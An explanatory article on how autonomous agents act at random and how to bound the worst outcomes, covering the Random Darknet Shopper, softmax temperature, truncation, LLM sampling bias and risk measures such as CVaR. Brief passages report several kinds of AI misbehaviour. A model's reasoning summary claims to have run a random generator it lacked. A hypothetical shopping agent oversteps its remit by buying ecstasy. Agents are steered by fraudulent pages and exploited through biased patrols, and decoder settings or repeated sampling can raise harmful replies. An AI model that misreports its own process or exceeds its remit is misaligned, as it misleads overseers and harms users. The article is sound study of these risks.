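# Random action selection in autonomous agents and how to bound its worst outcomes

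## What it means for an agent to act at random

An autonomous agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and takes actions that change it. Examples include a chess engine and a program that fills an online shopping basket. Many agents choose their actions partly by chance. Some designers want this so that an agent tries new things or is hard for an opponent to predict. Agents built on a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly drawing a word or piece of a word from a range of likely ones) usually act partly by chance even if nobody intended it. Such an agent can behave well thousands of times and then, on an unlucky draw, do something harmful. Keeping the unlucky draws within acceptable limits is partly a matter of mathematics and partly a matter of deciding what to limit. A 2014 art project is a useful example of getting that decision wrong.

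### The Random Darknet Shopper

Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work together as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, wrote a shopping program for an exhibition at the Kunst Halle, a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The exhibition was about the darknet, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymizing software. The artists set aside $100 a week for twelve weeks from the exhibition budget, as they recalled in Right Click Save's *The Art of Hacking Surveillance Systems* (2026). Each week the program, running on a laptop on the gallery wall, picked a random listing on an anonymous marketplace named Agora, paid for it in bitcoin and had the seller post it to the gallery. People stepped in only to solve the login puzzles that keep bots out, according to CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014).

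The first purchase was a set of British fire-brigade master keys, for about $30. Later purchases included Nike trainers, counterfeit Diesel jeans, a carton of Chesterfield cigarettes from Moldova, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a soft-drink can with a secret compartment, *The Lord of the Rings*, and scans of a credit card and a Hungarian passport. The sixth order, according to Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021), was ten ecstasy pills from Germany, for $48.

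The exhibition closed on 11 January 2015. The next day the St. Gallen public prosecutor seized the purchases and the computer, to destroy the drugs before they could endanger anyone. Three months later the prosecutor dropped the case and returned everything except the pills, which had tested positive for MDMA and which the authorities destroyed. According to the prosecutor's reasons, which the artists published and Vice reprinted, possessing the ecstasy had been a reasonable way to start a public debate, and the interest of the questions raised by the work justified showing the pills, even at a small risk to third parties. No court ruled on the case. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, attribute the outcome to the Swiss constitution's protection of art and warn that other countries may not offer the same protection.

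Accounts differ on how much of the haul was illegal. Vice counted thirteen items and called twelve of them legal. Gorton (2015), in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*, listed the counterfeit clothing, the untaxed cigarettes and the master keys as illegal too. Sophos reported that one seller could not deliver a handbag and refunded the money, which may be why other accounts give twelve items in all. The count of one illegal item probably reflects what the authorities cared about, since Christie (2017), in *Why did Swiss police arrest an algorithm?*, writes that the prosecutors were interested only in the pills. That count is therefore best read as a minimum.

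The weekly budget ensured that the project could not lose more than $1,200, whatever the program drew. But it limited nothing else, and price turned out to be a poor guide to harm. Halving the limit to $50 would still have let through both the pills and the keys, and a $40 limit would have stopped the pills but not the keys. The artists had anticipated some of this. Smoljo told CoinDesk that they had consulted a lawyer beforehand, partly because gallery staff who fetched a parcel from the post office might end up in possession of drugs. That harm would have fallen on people with no stake in the budget. Lagioia and Sartor consider a hypothetical version of the case in which the artists intended no crime, and locate the fault in the artists' failure to restrict the kinds of goods the program could buy or the websites it could visit.

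The ecstasy does not seem to have been bad luck. Vice seems too generous in thinking it possible, "maybe even likely", that the program would have ended up obeying the law. A reporter for The World (2015) who visited Agora found that it did seem to be mostly about drugs. If only one affordable listing in ten was a drug and the program gave every listing the same chance, twelve draws would include at least one drug with probability 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. If half the listings were drugs, the probability would exceed 99.9%.

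However, with drugs making up half the listings, one would expect about six drug purchases rather than the one that occurred. Either drugs were less common among the cheap listings than on the front page, or the program did not weigh all listings equally, or the artists were very lucky. Calling the selection "random" does not settle which explanation is right, because the word means only that more than one action has a chance of happening and does not specify how likely each action is.

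### Agents, policies and costs

Most of the vocabulary for stating those chances comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. McGill University's lecture slides *Multi-arm Bandits*, which follow the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement learning* (2018), describe an agent that receives an observation at each moment and chooses from a set of possible actions. Its goal is the largest long-term return. The return is the total of the rewards, each a number that scores how well one step served the task.

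The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the possible situations, the actions available in each, a rule giving the probability of each next situation once the agent has acted, and the reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next situation depends only on the present situation and action. Most shopping violates this assumption if the situation leaves out the past, because last week's order matters to this week's. The standard fix is to include whatever matters about the past in the present situation.

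An agent chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*, usually written π(*a*|*s*). The policy is deterministic if the agent always takes the same action in the same situation, and random if more than one action has a chance of being chosen. The support of a policy is the set of actions with a probability above zero. Going by its published description, the Random Darknet Shopper's support was every listing on Agora that fitted the week's budget.

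One full run of an agent, from the first situation to the last, is a trajectory. Its probability is a product:

P(trajectory) = P(*s*₀) × π(*a*₀|*s*₀) × P(*s*₁|*s*₀,*a*₀) × π(*a*₁|*s*₁) × …

The π factors come from the agent's policy and the P factors come from the world. The Shopper drew a handbag from its policy, but the seller's failure to deliver it was part of the world. A designer can rewrite the policy but can rarely do much about the world. Even a deterministic agent will sometimes produce bad trajectories if the world is random enough.

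Cost is a number that measures the harm an action or trajectory does. It is worth counting separately from reward because, in a single combined score, enough reward can offset any amount of harm. The Shopper's purchase of ecstasy would have had both a high reward and a high cost, since it was probably the exhibition's most valuable purchase, measured by public attention, and also the most harmful one legally.

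### Epsilon-greedy and softmax choice

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a dozen eggs from a particular listing. The agent has four possible actions: buy the listed eggs, buy a near substitute, buy six dozen by mistake, or pay the wrong seller. It scores them 5, 3, 1 and −3 according to how well each seems to serve the request. The losses to the user, which the agent does not see, are $0, $2, $25 and $500.

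A greedy agent always takes the action with the best score. An epsilon-greedy agent does this with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks uniformly from all the actions, including the best one. With ε at 0.1, the agent has a 92.5% chance of buying the listed eggs and a 2.5% chance of taking each of the other three actions. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* points out that the rule's weakness is treating every action other than the best one alike, so the agent is as likely to pay the wrong seller as to buy a slightly different box of eggs.

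Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann choice, ties the probability of each action to its score *Q*(*a*):

π(*a*) = exp(*Q*(*a*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*Q*(*b*)/*T*)

The sum runs over all available actions *b*, so that the probabilities add up to one. *T* is the temperature, a positive number. A high temperature spreads the probabilities out, and a low one concentrates them on the actions with the best scores. At temperature 1, the four exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1, 2.7 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum, about 171.3, gives the probabilities.

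| Action | Score | Loss | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, *T* = 1 | Softmax, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the listed eggs | 5 | $0 | 92.5% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| Buy a near substitute | 3 | $2 | 2.5% | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Buy six dozen | 1 | $25 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| Pay the wrong seller | −3 | $500 | 2.5% | 0.029% | 1.2% |

An agent using epsilon-greedy selection buys the right eggs more often than one using softmax at temperature 1, but it pays the wrong seller 86 times as often. To lower that rate to softmax's 0.029%, the designer would have to cut ε to about 0.0012, which leaves roughly one random choice in 860 orders.

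Softmax is very sensitive to its temperature, *T*. Doubling *T* from 1 to 2 makes the agent about 41 times as likely to pay the wrong seller, but only about a quarter less likely to buy the right eggs. For a household that orders once a week, paying the wrong seller goes from about once in 66 years to about once in 19 months. This happens because the ratio between any two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores divided by *T*. The right eggs score 8 points more than the wrong seller, so the odds between them are e⁸, or 2,981 to 1, at temperature 1 and e⁴, or about 55 to 1, at temperature 2. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of every such ratio, so the largest ratios shrink the most.

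Because an exponential is never zero, every action keeps some probability at any temperature above zero, however badly it scores. The formula also uses only the agent's scores and doesn't account for the losses an action could cause. If a fraudulent page looks convincing and the agent scores the wrong seller at 4 instead of −3, the probability of paying that seller at temperature 1 rises from 0.029% to 24%. If the agent scores it at 6, lowering the temperature raises the probability further, and a greedy agent pays the fraudster every time.

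### Why designers randomize

The textbook reason for acting at random despite these risks is learning. According to the slides from McGill University, an agent that does not know the true values of its actions must both try them out and prefer those that look best. If a seller's first delivery of eggs arrives broken, a greedy agent may never order there again, and so never find out that the breakage was a fluke. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best now in order to learn what they lead to. The need for it declines as the agent learns, so *Exploration and Exploitation* suggests starting with a high ε and reducing it over time.

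Agents also act at random to keep opponents from predicting them. In rock-paper-scissors, a good enough observer can beat any fixed pattern but can't exploit a player who picks each move with probability one third. Guards vary their patrols for the same reason. In these settings, removing an action can leave the agent worse off. If a player never plays scissors, for example, the opponent can play paper without risk of losing, since paper beats rock and ties with paper.

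Chance also produces variety. According to Kunsthaus Zurich, the Shopper drew at random to guarantee a wide selection from thousands of listings. Variety also helps a program that searches for solutions. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success, while ten copies of the same attempt still have only a 20% chance. This variety need not be dangerous, because the agent can generate many candidates, check them, and act on only one. The Shopper paid for the listings it drew without checking them first.

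Sometimes a designer randomizes to keep the average cost within a limit. If one course of action costs nothing and a better one costs 10, taking the better one 40% of the time keeps the average at 4. A designer may also randomize out of caution. A very high score is sometimes a sign that the scoring has gone wrong, and an agent that draws from a range of ordinary, good enough actions is less exposed to the error.

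### Chosen randomness and by-product randomness

In all these cases somebody wanted the randomness. Weisskopf said in Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity* that the Shopper's makers like "to introduce an element of losing control". When randomness has a purpose, a designer can ask how much of it the purpose requires. If the Shopper had drawn only from books, clothes and household goods, it would still have filled the gallery with a varied collection. But that collection would have shown less about the darknet, and the artists might reasonably have refused the restriction.

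Randomness can also be a by-product of how an agent produces text. An agent built on a language model may sample each word from a softmax distribution over possible next words, and those words may name the product, quantity and seller in a grocery order. This sampling can give the order a small chance of going to the wrong account, even though nobody intended it.

An agent can be unpredictable without acting at random. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes a hypothetical "Random Shopper" that buys necessities for college dormitories, at first only from Amazon. It learns from its users that other websites are cheaper and that people understand "necessities" broadly, and one day it buys ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Despite its name, such a program need not involve any chance. A deterministic policy that has learned the wrong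 lesson would make the same purchase every time the situation recurred, and adjusting ε or temperature would not prevent it.

Removing a possible action can do less harm when the randomness is a by-product than when it serves a purpose. An explorer that never tries an unfamiliar seller misses what it could have learned, and a rock-paper-scissors player who never plays one of the moves loses more games. But a user who wants a dozen eggs gains nothing from the one order in 3,440 that pays the wrong seller, so a designer who can remove that action without disturbing the others loses nothing by doing so.

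## Temperature, truncation and the randomness of language models

Language models have settings that seem suited to removing such an action. A model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and a program called the decoder draws each token from softmax probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary. Changing the temperature never reduces any of these probabilities to zero, but truncation does. The decoder drops the least likely tokens before it draws, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

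### Top-k, top-p and min-p

To illustrate the three common truncation rules, we use the grocery agent and pretend for now that it draws whole actions. At temperature 1, it has an 86.7% chance of buying the listed eggs, an 11.7% chance of buying a near substitute, a 1.6% chance of buying six dozen and a 0.029% chance of paying the wrong seller.

Top-k keeps a fixed number of actions. With k at 2, the decoder keeps the eggs and the substitute. Their probabilities sum to 98.4%, so the decoder divides each probability by 0.984, which gives 88.1% and 11.9%. The other two actions then have zero probability.

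Top-p keeps options in order from the most likely until their total probability reaches p. The eggs alone make 86.7%, and adding the substitute brings the total to 98.4%, so with p at 0.95 the decoder again keeps only the first two actions. With p at 0.99, it would keep six dozen as well.

Min-p keeps only the actions whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely action's. With min-p at 0.1, the threshold is a tenth of the highest probability, here 8.7%, so the same two actions remain. An action is kept if its score is within 2.3 points of the best one at temperature 1, or within 4.6 points at temperature 2.

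The rules give the same result here, but their results differ when the temperature or the scores change. The table assumes the decoder applies temperature before it truncates, as in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run.

| Situation | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | Eggs, substitute | Eggs, substitute | Eggs, substitute |
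| Temperature 2 | Eggs, substitute | Eggs, substitute, six dozen | Eggs, substitute, six dozen |
| Temperature 1, fraudulent page lifts the wrong seller's score to 4 | Eggs, wrong seller | Eggs, wrong seller, substitute | Eggs, wrong seller, substitute |

In the last row, no rule removes the action that costs $500. Top-k drops the harmless substitute and redistributes its probability among the remaining actions, which raises the chance of paying the fraudster from 24% to 27%. The rules still work as designed, because they were never meant to prevent harm. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) note in *DORA Explorer* that top-k, top-p and min-p are all meant to produce fluent text that does not repeat itself.

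### Tokens and actions

Truncation protects a real language-model agent less than the table suggests, because it applies to individual tokens and the agent acts on whole texts. The model writes a passage, and the surrounding program extracts an action from it, such as an order with a product, a quantity and a seller.

Truncation may not remove an unlikely text if each of its tokens is fairly likely. Suppose the text that pays the wrong seller is ten tokens long and each token has a 44% chance when its turn comes. The whole text then has a chance of 0.44¹⁰, or about 0.03%, similar to that of the wrong seller in the grocery example. At each step, at most one other token can be more likely, with a chance of at most 56%. Top-k therefore keeps the 44% token whenever k is 2 or more, top-p keeps it whenever p is above 0.56, and min-p keeps it at any setting up to 0.78. Typical settings are far looser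 than these.

Truncation can even make the bad order more likely. If the decoder drops 5% of the probability at each of the ten steps, the probability of each surviving token rises slightly, from 44% to 46.3% for each token in the bad order. The chance of the whole text then rises from 0.027% to 0.045%.

An action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every text that leads to it. Gurjar and colleagues point out that two differently worded outputs can amount to the same action, while "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one token but are different actions. A harmful action could therefore be fairly likely even if each phrasing of it is unlikely.

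Models that reason in writing before they act add a further difficulty, because the reasoning may already have committed the model to a particular answer (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*). If an agent has just written three sentences about why a certain seller is the cheapest, the seller's name may follow with a probability near 1, which leaves the decoder nothing to cut. The agent made the choice earlier, in an ordinary phrase that no truncation rule would have dropped.

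Part of the confusion comes from the word "action". Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually treat each token as the action, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Truncation does shrink the policy's support over tokens, but a user loses money on orders, and the support over orders may hardly change.

Truncation is still useful. If every text that pays the wrong seller needs some very unlikely token, such as a garbled digit in an account number, truncation removes the action completely. But it only removes unlikely tokens, and texts that cause bad outcomes often consist of likely ones. The small amount of direct evidence fits this. *SafeChain* (2025), a study of models that reason at length, found that changing p and k made no significant difference to the safety of their replies.

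### Asking a model to choose at random

Sometimes the designer wants randomness, for example when a guard must vary their patrols. The obvious approach is to tell the model which probabilities to use. Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models can follow this instruction.

Researchers asked models for one draw from a stated distribution, such as a digit from 0 to 9 with equal chances, in each of 1,024 separate calls. Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models all failed to reproduce the distribution. They favoured certain numbers, such as 7 and 42, and values near the middle of a range. The order of the options also affected their choices. Given the list left, right, up, down, fire, the models leaned towards "up", but when "up" and "down" were moved to the front, they leaned towards "left" and "right". In the main comparison of four models, the probability that a correct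 sampler would produce results at least as far off as a model's was at most about 2 in 10⁴².

The models' written reasoning usually described the distribution correctly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning summary described running a random number generator and getting a 3, but the model had no such generator, and it then answered 8.

The patrol game shows what this costs. A security agent inspects one of four servers on each request. An attacker who has watched the agent for long enough attacks one server, and succeeds unless the agent inspects that server. If the agent inspects the servers with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, the attacker does best to pick the server with the smallest probability, and succeeds with probability

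1 − min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄)

An attacker who targets the server inspected least often succeeds at least 75% of the time, because the smallest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is at most 0.25. The agent can limit the attacker to 75% only by inspecting all four servers equally often.

The prompt asked the models to select each server with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, the attacker's best success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An agent using either of the latter two would stop about one attack in a thousand, whereas choosing with a fair four-sided die would stop one in four.

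These figures are for an attacker who has learned the agent's habits. An attacker who picks a server at random succeeds 75% of the time however biased the agent is, because the four inspection probabilities still average one quarter. The bias therefore does no harm until an attacker learns it, which makes it easy to miss in testing.

Changing the decoder's settings did not remove the bias. On the number-drawing tasks, Gu and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1 and top-k from 10 to no limit, one at a time, and the models failed the tests at every setting. Temperatures from 2.5 to 10 brought the results closer to the target, but the models still failed and often stopped giving answers in the required format.

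Suppose a model favours server C over server B by 1,000 to 1 at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 10 takes the tenth root of that ratio, which leaves a bias of about 2 to 1. It does the same to every irrelevant token. A token a million times less likely than C becomes only about four times less likely, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of such tokens. A temperature high enough to make the four letters nearly equally likely would therefore make the model write mostly nonsense.

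The bias seems to come largely from post-training, in which a base model that has learned only to predict text is trained further to follow instructions, reason or please its users. Gu and colleagues turned off written reasoning, asked for a random digit and read the probabilities of the first token. In the post-trained Qwen3-8B, two of the ten digits shared 97% of the probability. In OLMo3-7B-Think, from another model family, the digit 3 alone had 69%. The base versions of both models gave each digit a probability between about 5% and 14%, which is uneven but far closer to a fair draw. Larger models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.0 Pro, also failed.

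### Drawing the random number outside the model

The same models did much better when the prompt contained a random number. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by seven, rounded down to 4 and returned the colour at position 4, counting from zero. Across many such prompts, the results from Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did not differ detectably from a fair draw in the tests. For bell-curve distributions, models needed at least 8 billion parameters to do this. Models could also work through the steps of a random number generator when the prompt supplied its code and a seed, which is its starting number. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters matched the true output over 90% of the time. When the models had to pick their own seed, their results were biased again.

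Letting the model write and run its own code helped less than one might expect. The programs called a standard random function, but the environment seems to have started from the same seed every time, so the results barely varied. Telling the model to seed the generator from the clock fixed this, as long as the model followed the instruction and no two calls ran at almost the same moment.

Designers should therefore draw the random number outside the model, in ordinary code that keeps its state between calls. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models access to such a sampler. An even simpler design would be enough for the patrol game, in which one line of code picks the server and the model only inspects it.

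DORA Explorer, the method of Gurjar and colleagues, applies the idea to unequal probabilities. The model lists several candidate actions. The program discards those the agent has already tried in the same situation, scores the rest by how likely and how consistent their wording is, and draws one by softmax over whole actions. In their test on a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates, Llama 3.1 8B with DORA picked the best arm 70% of the time over 500 choices, compared with 68% for plain sampling at temperature 1.5. The more important advantage for bounding harm is that the designer has a list of actions with their probabilities and can remove any of them. However, DORA's scores measure how natural an action's wording is to the model, so a well-worded payment to a fraudster would score well.

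### Temperature and success at tasks

Designers also raise the temperature because doing so can make an agent more capable. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm placed objects in a cupboard. It fitted in 52.6% of the objects at temperature 0, 60.0% at 1.25 and 59.8% at 1.5, but 49.5% at 1.75 and 47.0% at 2.0.

The robot's program samples several candidate actions, a second model scores each one, and the arm carries out only the one with the best score, so the finding is not a case for acting at random. At temperature 0 the candidates are nearly identical, and the result is about the same as with a single candidate, 53.0%. A moderate temperature gives the scorer different actions to choose from. Above 1.5, according to Hong and colleagues, too many candidates are incoherent or physically impossible for the scoring to compensate.

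The pattern is less regular for agents that act directly on each draw. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues. DeepSWE, a model tuned for coding, solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 when run with one simple supporting program. Devstral-2, a larger coding model, solved 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, which is no real difference. Each model's higher temperature was the one its makers suggest. For Devstral-2 that was close to zero, so the comparison is little evidence of how a high temperature would affect it.

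The same runs show how much results can depend on chance. With a more elaborate supporting program, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. Someone who can test each result before using it gets close to the 52.9% rate, but a shopper whose agent places a single order can't choose among several attempts.

### Temperature and harmful replies

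Evidence on harm is conflicting and comes mostly from written replies to harmful requests, which are only a rough guide to how an agent would act if it had access to, for example, a bank card.

*SafeChain* found that replies became less safe as temperature rose. For one small reasoning model, R1-7B, the safety score fell from 30% to under 20% by temperature 1.2. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the decoder's settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful replies, and proposes a decoder that preserves refusals at high temperatures. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 over five training runs per model and found widely overlapping results, with no discernible effect for models built on Mistral. Two comparisons that each used a single training run might therefore have reached opposite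 conclusions.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model, though some of those changes were errors by the labelling model. At temperature 1.0, it changed for 13% to 24%. But full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies, perhaps because the models wrote less coherent answers.

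So the average improved while individual replies became less predictable. The average matters to someone who asks once, but someone who can ask the same thing fifty times needs only one bad reply, and a higher temperature gives more requests some chance of producing one. On this evidence, lowering the temperature is a reasonable precaution for an agent that spends money, but I would not expect it to keep harm below any particular level.

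### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical runs

At temperature 0, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so decoders take the highest-scoring token instead. This removes the random draw, but the output can still vary because the scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then 0.4 again gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small amounts first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this rounding can change a language model's output. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch affects the order of addition. A difference in the last digit can then change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and every later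 token depends on that choice.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in a September 2025 post that changing batch sizes are the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying answers to the same prompt (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because batch size depends on how many requests a service is handling, other people's use of the service can affect what an agent buys.

How often the same prompt produces different text depends heavily on the set-up. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed the batch around one fixed prompt and saw the output diverge at the 58th token in one case out of four, but the divergence did not recur in repeated tests. Replacing the software that computes attention, one part of the model, had a much larger effect. It changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts, whereas repeated runs with the same software differed on under 1%. An agent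 may therefore behave consistently for months and then change in many ways after a routine update.

The longer a run, the more a small early difference can grow. In the coding experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of DeepSWE typically diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0, out of many thousands. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Truncation would not have helped, because both phrases are ordinary.

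Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects them and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also lets the user fix a seed for each request, so even a run at temperature 1 can be repeated exactly. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database from changing, and a shopping agent may find a new price or a sold-out listing on its next visit.

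A model that repeats its choices exactly can also repeat a mistake. In 90% of its runs of the bandit test at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B never chose the best arm in the second half. The averages are consistent with the model choosing one arm at the start of each run and keeping it for all 500 choices.

When many users of the same agent meet the same fraudulent page, some of them lose money at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 either all of them do or none do. Suppose 1,000 households meet such a page, and their agents score the fraudulent seller at 4 and the right eggs at 5. At temperature 0 all the agents buy the right eggs, while at temperature 1 about 240 pay the fraudster. If a slightly more convincing page raises the seller's score to 6, about 700 agents pay at temperature 1, and all 1,000 pay at temperature 0, losing $500,000 in total. The mistake at temperature 0 is at least easier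 to find, since one test on that page would reveal it.

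## Ways to define an unacceptable tail

The tail of a policy is the set of its rare, high-loss outcomes. To limit the tail, a designer has to reduce the probability distribution of losses to one number. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which of two agents counts as safer.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017) treat the value of a risk measure as a deposit in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. They imagine a certification agency that lets a robot operate only after its owner sets aside money to cover the harm it may do. An agency that cares only about averages requires the expected cost, and the most cautious agency requires the largest possible cost. Other common risk measures usually fall between these two.

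### Five limits on a grocery order

Let *Z* be the loss from one order. At temperature 1, the grocery agent loses $0 with probability 86.7%, $2 with probability 11.7%, $25 with probability 1.6% and $500 with probability 0.029%.

The expected cost is the sum of the losses, each multiplied by its probability:

E[*Z*] = 0.117 × $2 + 0.0159 × $25 + 0.00029 × $500 ≈ $0.78

A limit on the expected loss has the form E[*Z*] ≤ *c*. It suits someone who pays for many orders and can afford any single loss. A retailer that refunds the mistakes on a million independent orders will pay about $777,000, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 2% or 3%. A household that orders once a week expects to lose about $40 a year, but it could lose $500 on a single order. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average.

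A chance constraint limits the probability of a loss of a given size:

P(*Z* ≥ *c*) ≤ δ

With *c* at $25, the grocery agent's probability is 1.6%, so it would meet a 2% limit but not a 1% limit. Chance constraints suit cases with a clear line between success and failure. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot hitting an obstacle. For a household, the line might be a loss that leaves it unable to pay the rent.

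Value at risk (VaR) starts from the probability and asks for the loss. At a confidence level α, it is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least α:

VaR(*Z*) = min{*z* : P(*Z* ≤ *z*) ≥ α}

The 99% value at risk is $25, because the loss stays within $25 over 99.9% of the time but within $2 only 98.4% of the time. This measure suits someone who has decided how often they can tolerate a bad outcome and wants to know how much cash covers the losses the rest of the time. Requiring a 99% value at risk of at most $25 is the same as requiring at most a 1% chance of losing more than $25.

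Neither the chance constraint nor the value at risk depends on how large the losses beyond the line are. If the wrong seller could take $50,000 instead of $500, the two figures would still be 1.6% and $25. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which one policy's loss is 1, 2 or 3 and another's is 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% in both cases. At a 70% level, value at risk favours the second policy, because 1.99 is less than 2.

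Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average of the worst cases. For the worst 1% of grocery orders, the wrong seller accounts for 0.029 percentage points and six-dozen orders fill the remaining 0.971:

CVaR(*Z*) = (0.00029 × $500 + 0.00971 × $25) / 0.01 ≈ $39

The general formula gives the same answer:

CVaR(*Z*) = min over *v* of { *v* + E[max(*Z* − *v*, 0)] / (1 − α) }

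The best *v* is the value at risk, here $25, and the second term adds about $14 for the losses beyond it. Averaging all losses of $25 or more would give $33.50, because those losses make up 1.6% of orders, not just the worst 1%. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) shows that such shortcuts can lose some of the measure's useful properties when many outcomes have the same loss, as they do here. CVaR suits an insurer, or anyone else who has to pay for the bad cases and needs to know how bad they are.

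Finally, a designer can require that the loss stay within *c* in every run, which means P(*Z* ≤ *c*) = 1. For the grocery agent, *c* can't be below $500 while the policy can still choose the wrong seller. This limit suits a harm that nobody could repair or pay for.

The three policies from the start of the grocery example compare as follows.

| Measure | Softmax, *T* = 1 | Softmax, *T* = 2 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
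|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $0.78 | $8.73 | $13.18 |
| Chance of losing $25 or more | 1.6% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| 99% value at risk | $25 | $500 | $500 |
| Average of the worst 1% | $39 | $500 | $500 |
| Worst case | $500 | $500 | $500 |

Softmax at temperature 2 has a lower expected loss than epsilon-greedy but does worse on the chance constraint. All three policies have the same worst case, regardless of how often each one pays the wrong seller.

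### Equal averages, different tails

Suppose one agent buys the near substitute in half of its orders and the right eggs in the rest. Another almost always buys the right eggs but pays the wrong seller once in 500 orders. Both lose $1 per order on average.

| Measure | Substitute half the time | Wrong seller once in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 | $1 |
| 99% value at risk | $2 | $0 |
| Average of the worst 1% | $2 | $100 |
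| Worst case | $2 | $500 |

The two agents have the same expected loss. The agent that pays fraudsters has the lower value at risk because it pays them less than 1% of the time, but its conditional value at risk (CVaR) is 50 times the other agent's.

A related fault of value at risk is that its value for several orders together can exceed the sum of its values for each order. For the agent that pays the wrong seller once in 500 orders, one order has a 99% value at risk of $0. Six independent orders have a 1.2% chance of including at least one such payment, so their joint value at risk is $500. CVaR, the average of the worst 1%, is $100 for one order and about $503 for six, which is less than six times $100. Theorists call a measure subadditive if the combined risk never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. Subadditivity is one of the four conditions for a coherent risk measure, and CVaR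 meets all four. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

Penalizing the spread of losses can give a better controller a worse score. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely circumstances. The first has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first does better in one circumstance and equally well in the others. But if the score is the average loss plus the variance, the first gets a worse score, 3.75 against 3.44, because its losses vary more.

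### Limits on actions, runs, users and deployments

A small probability per action grows as the agent keeps acting. If each of *N* independent actions goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For the grocery agent at temperature 1, the answer depends on what the designer counts.

| What the limit covers | Orders | Chance of paying the wrong seller at least once |
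|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.029% |
| One run with 20 orders | 20 | 0.58% |
| One user, weekly for ten years | 520 | 14% |
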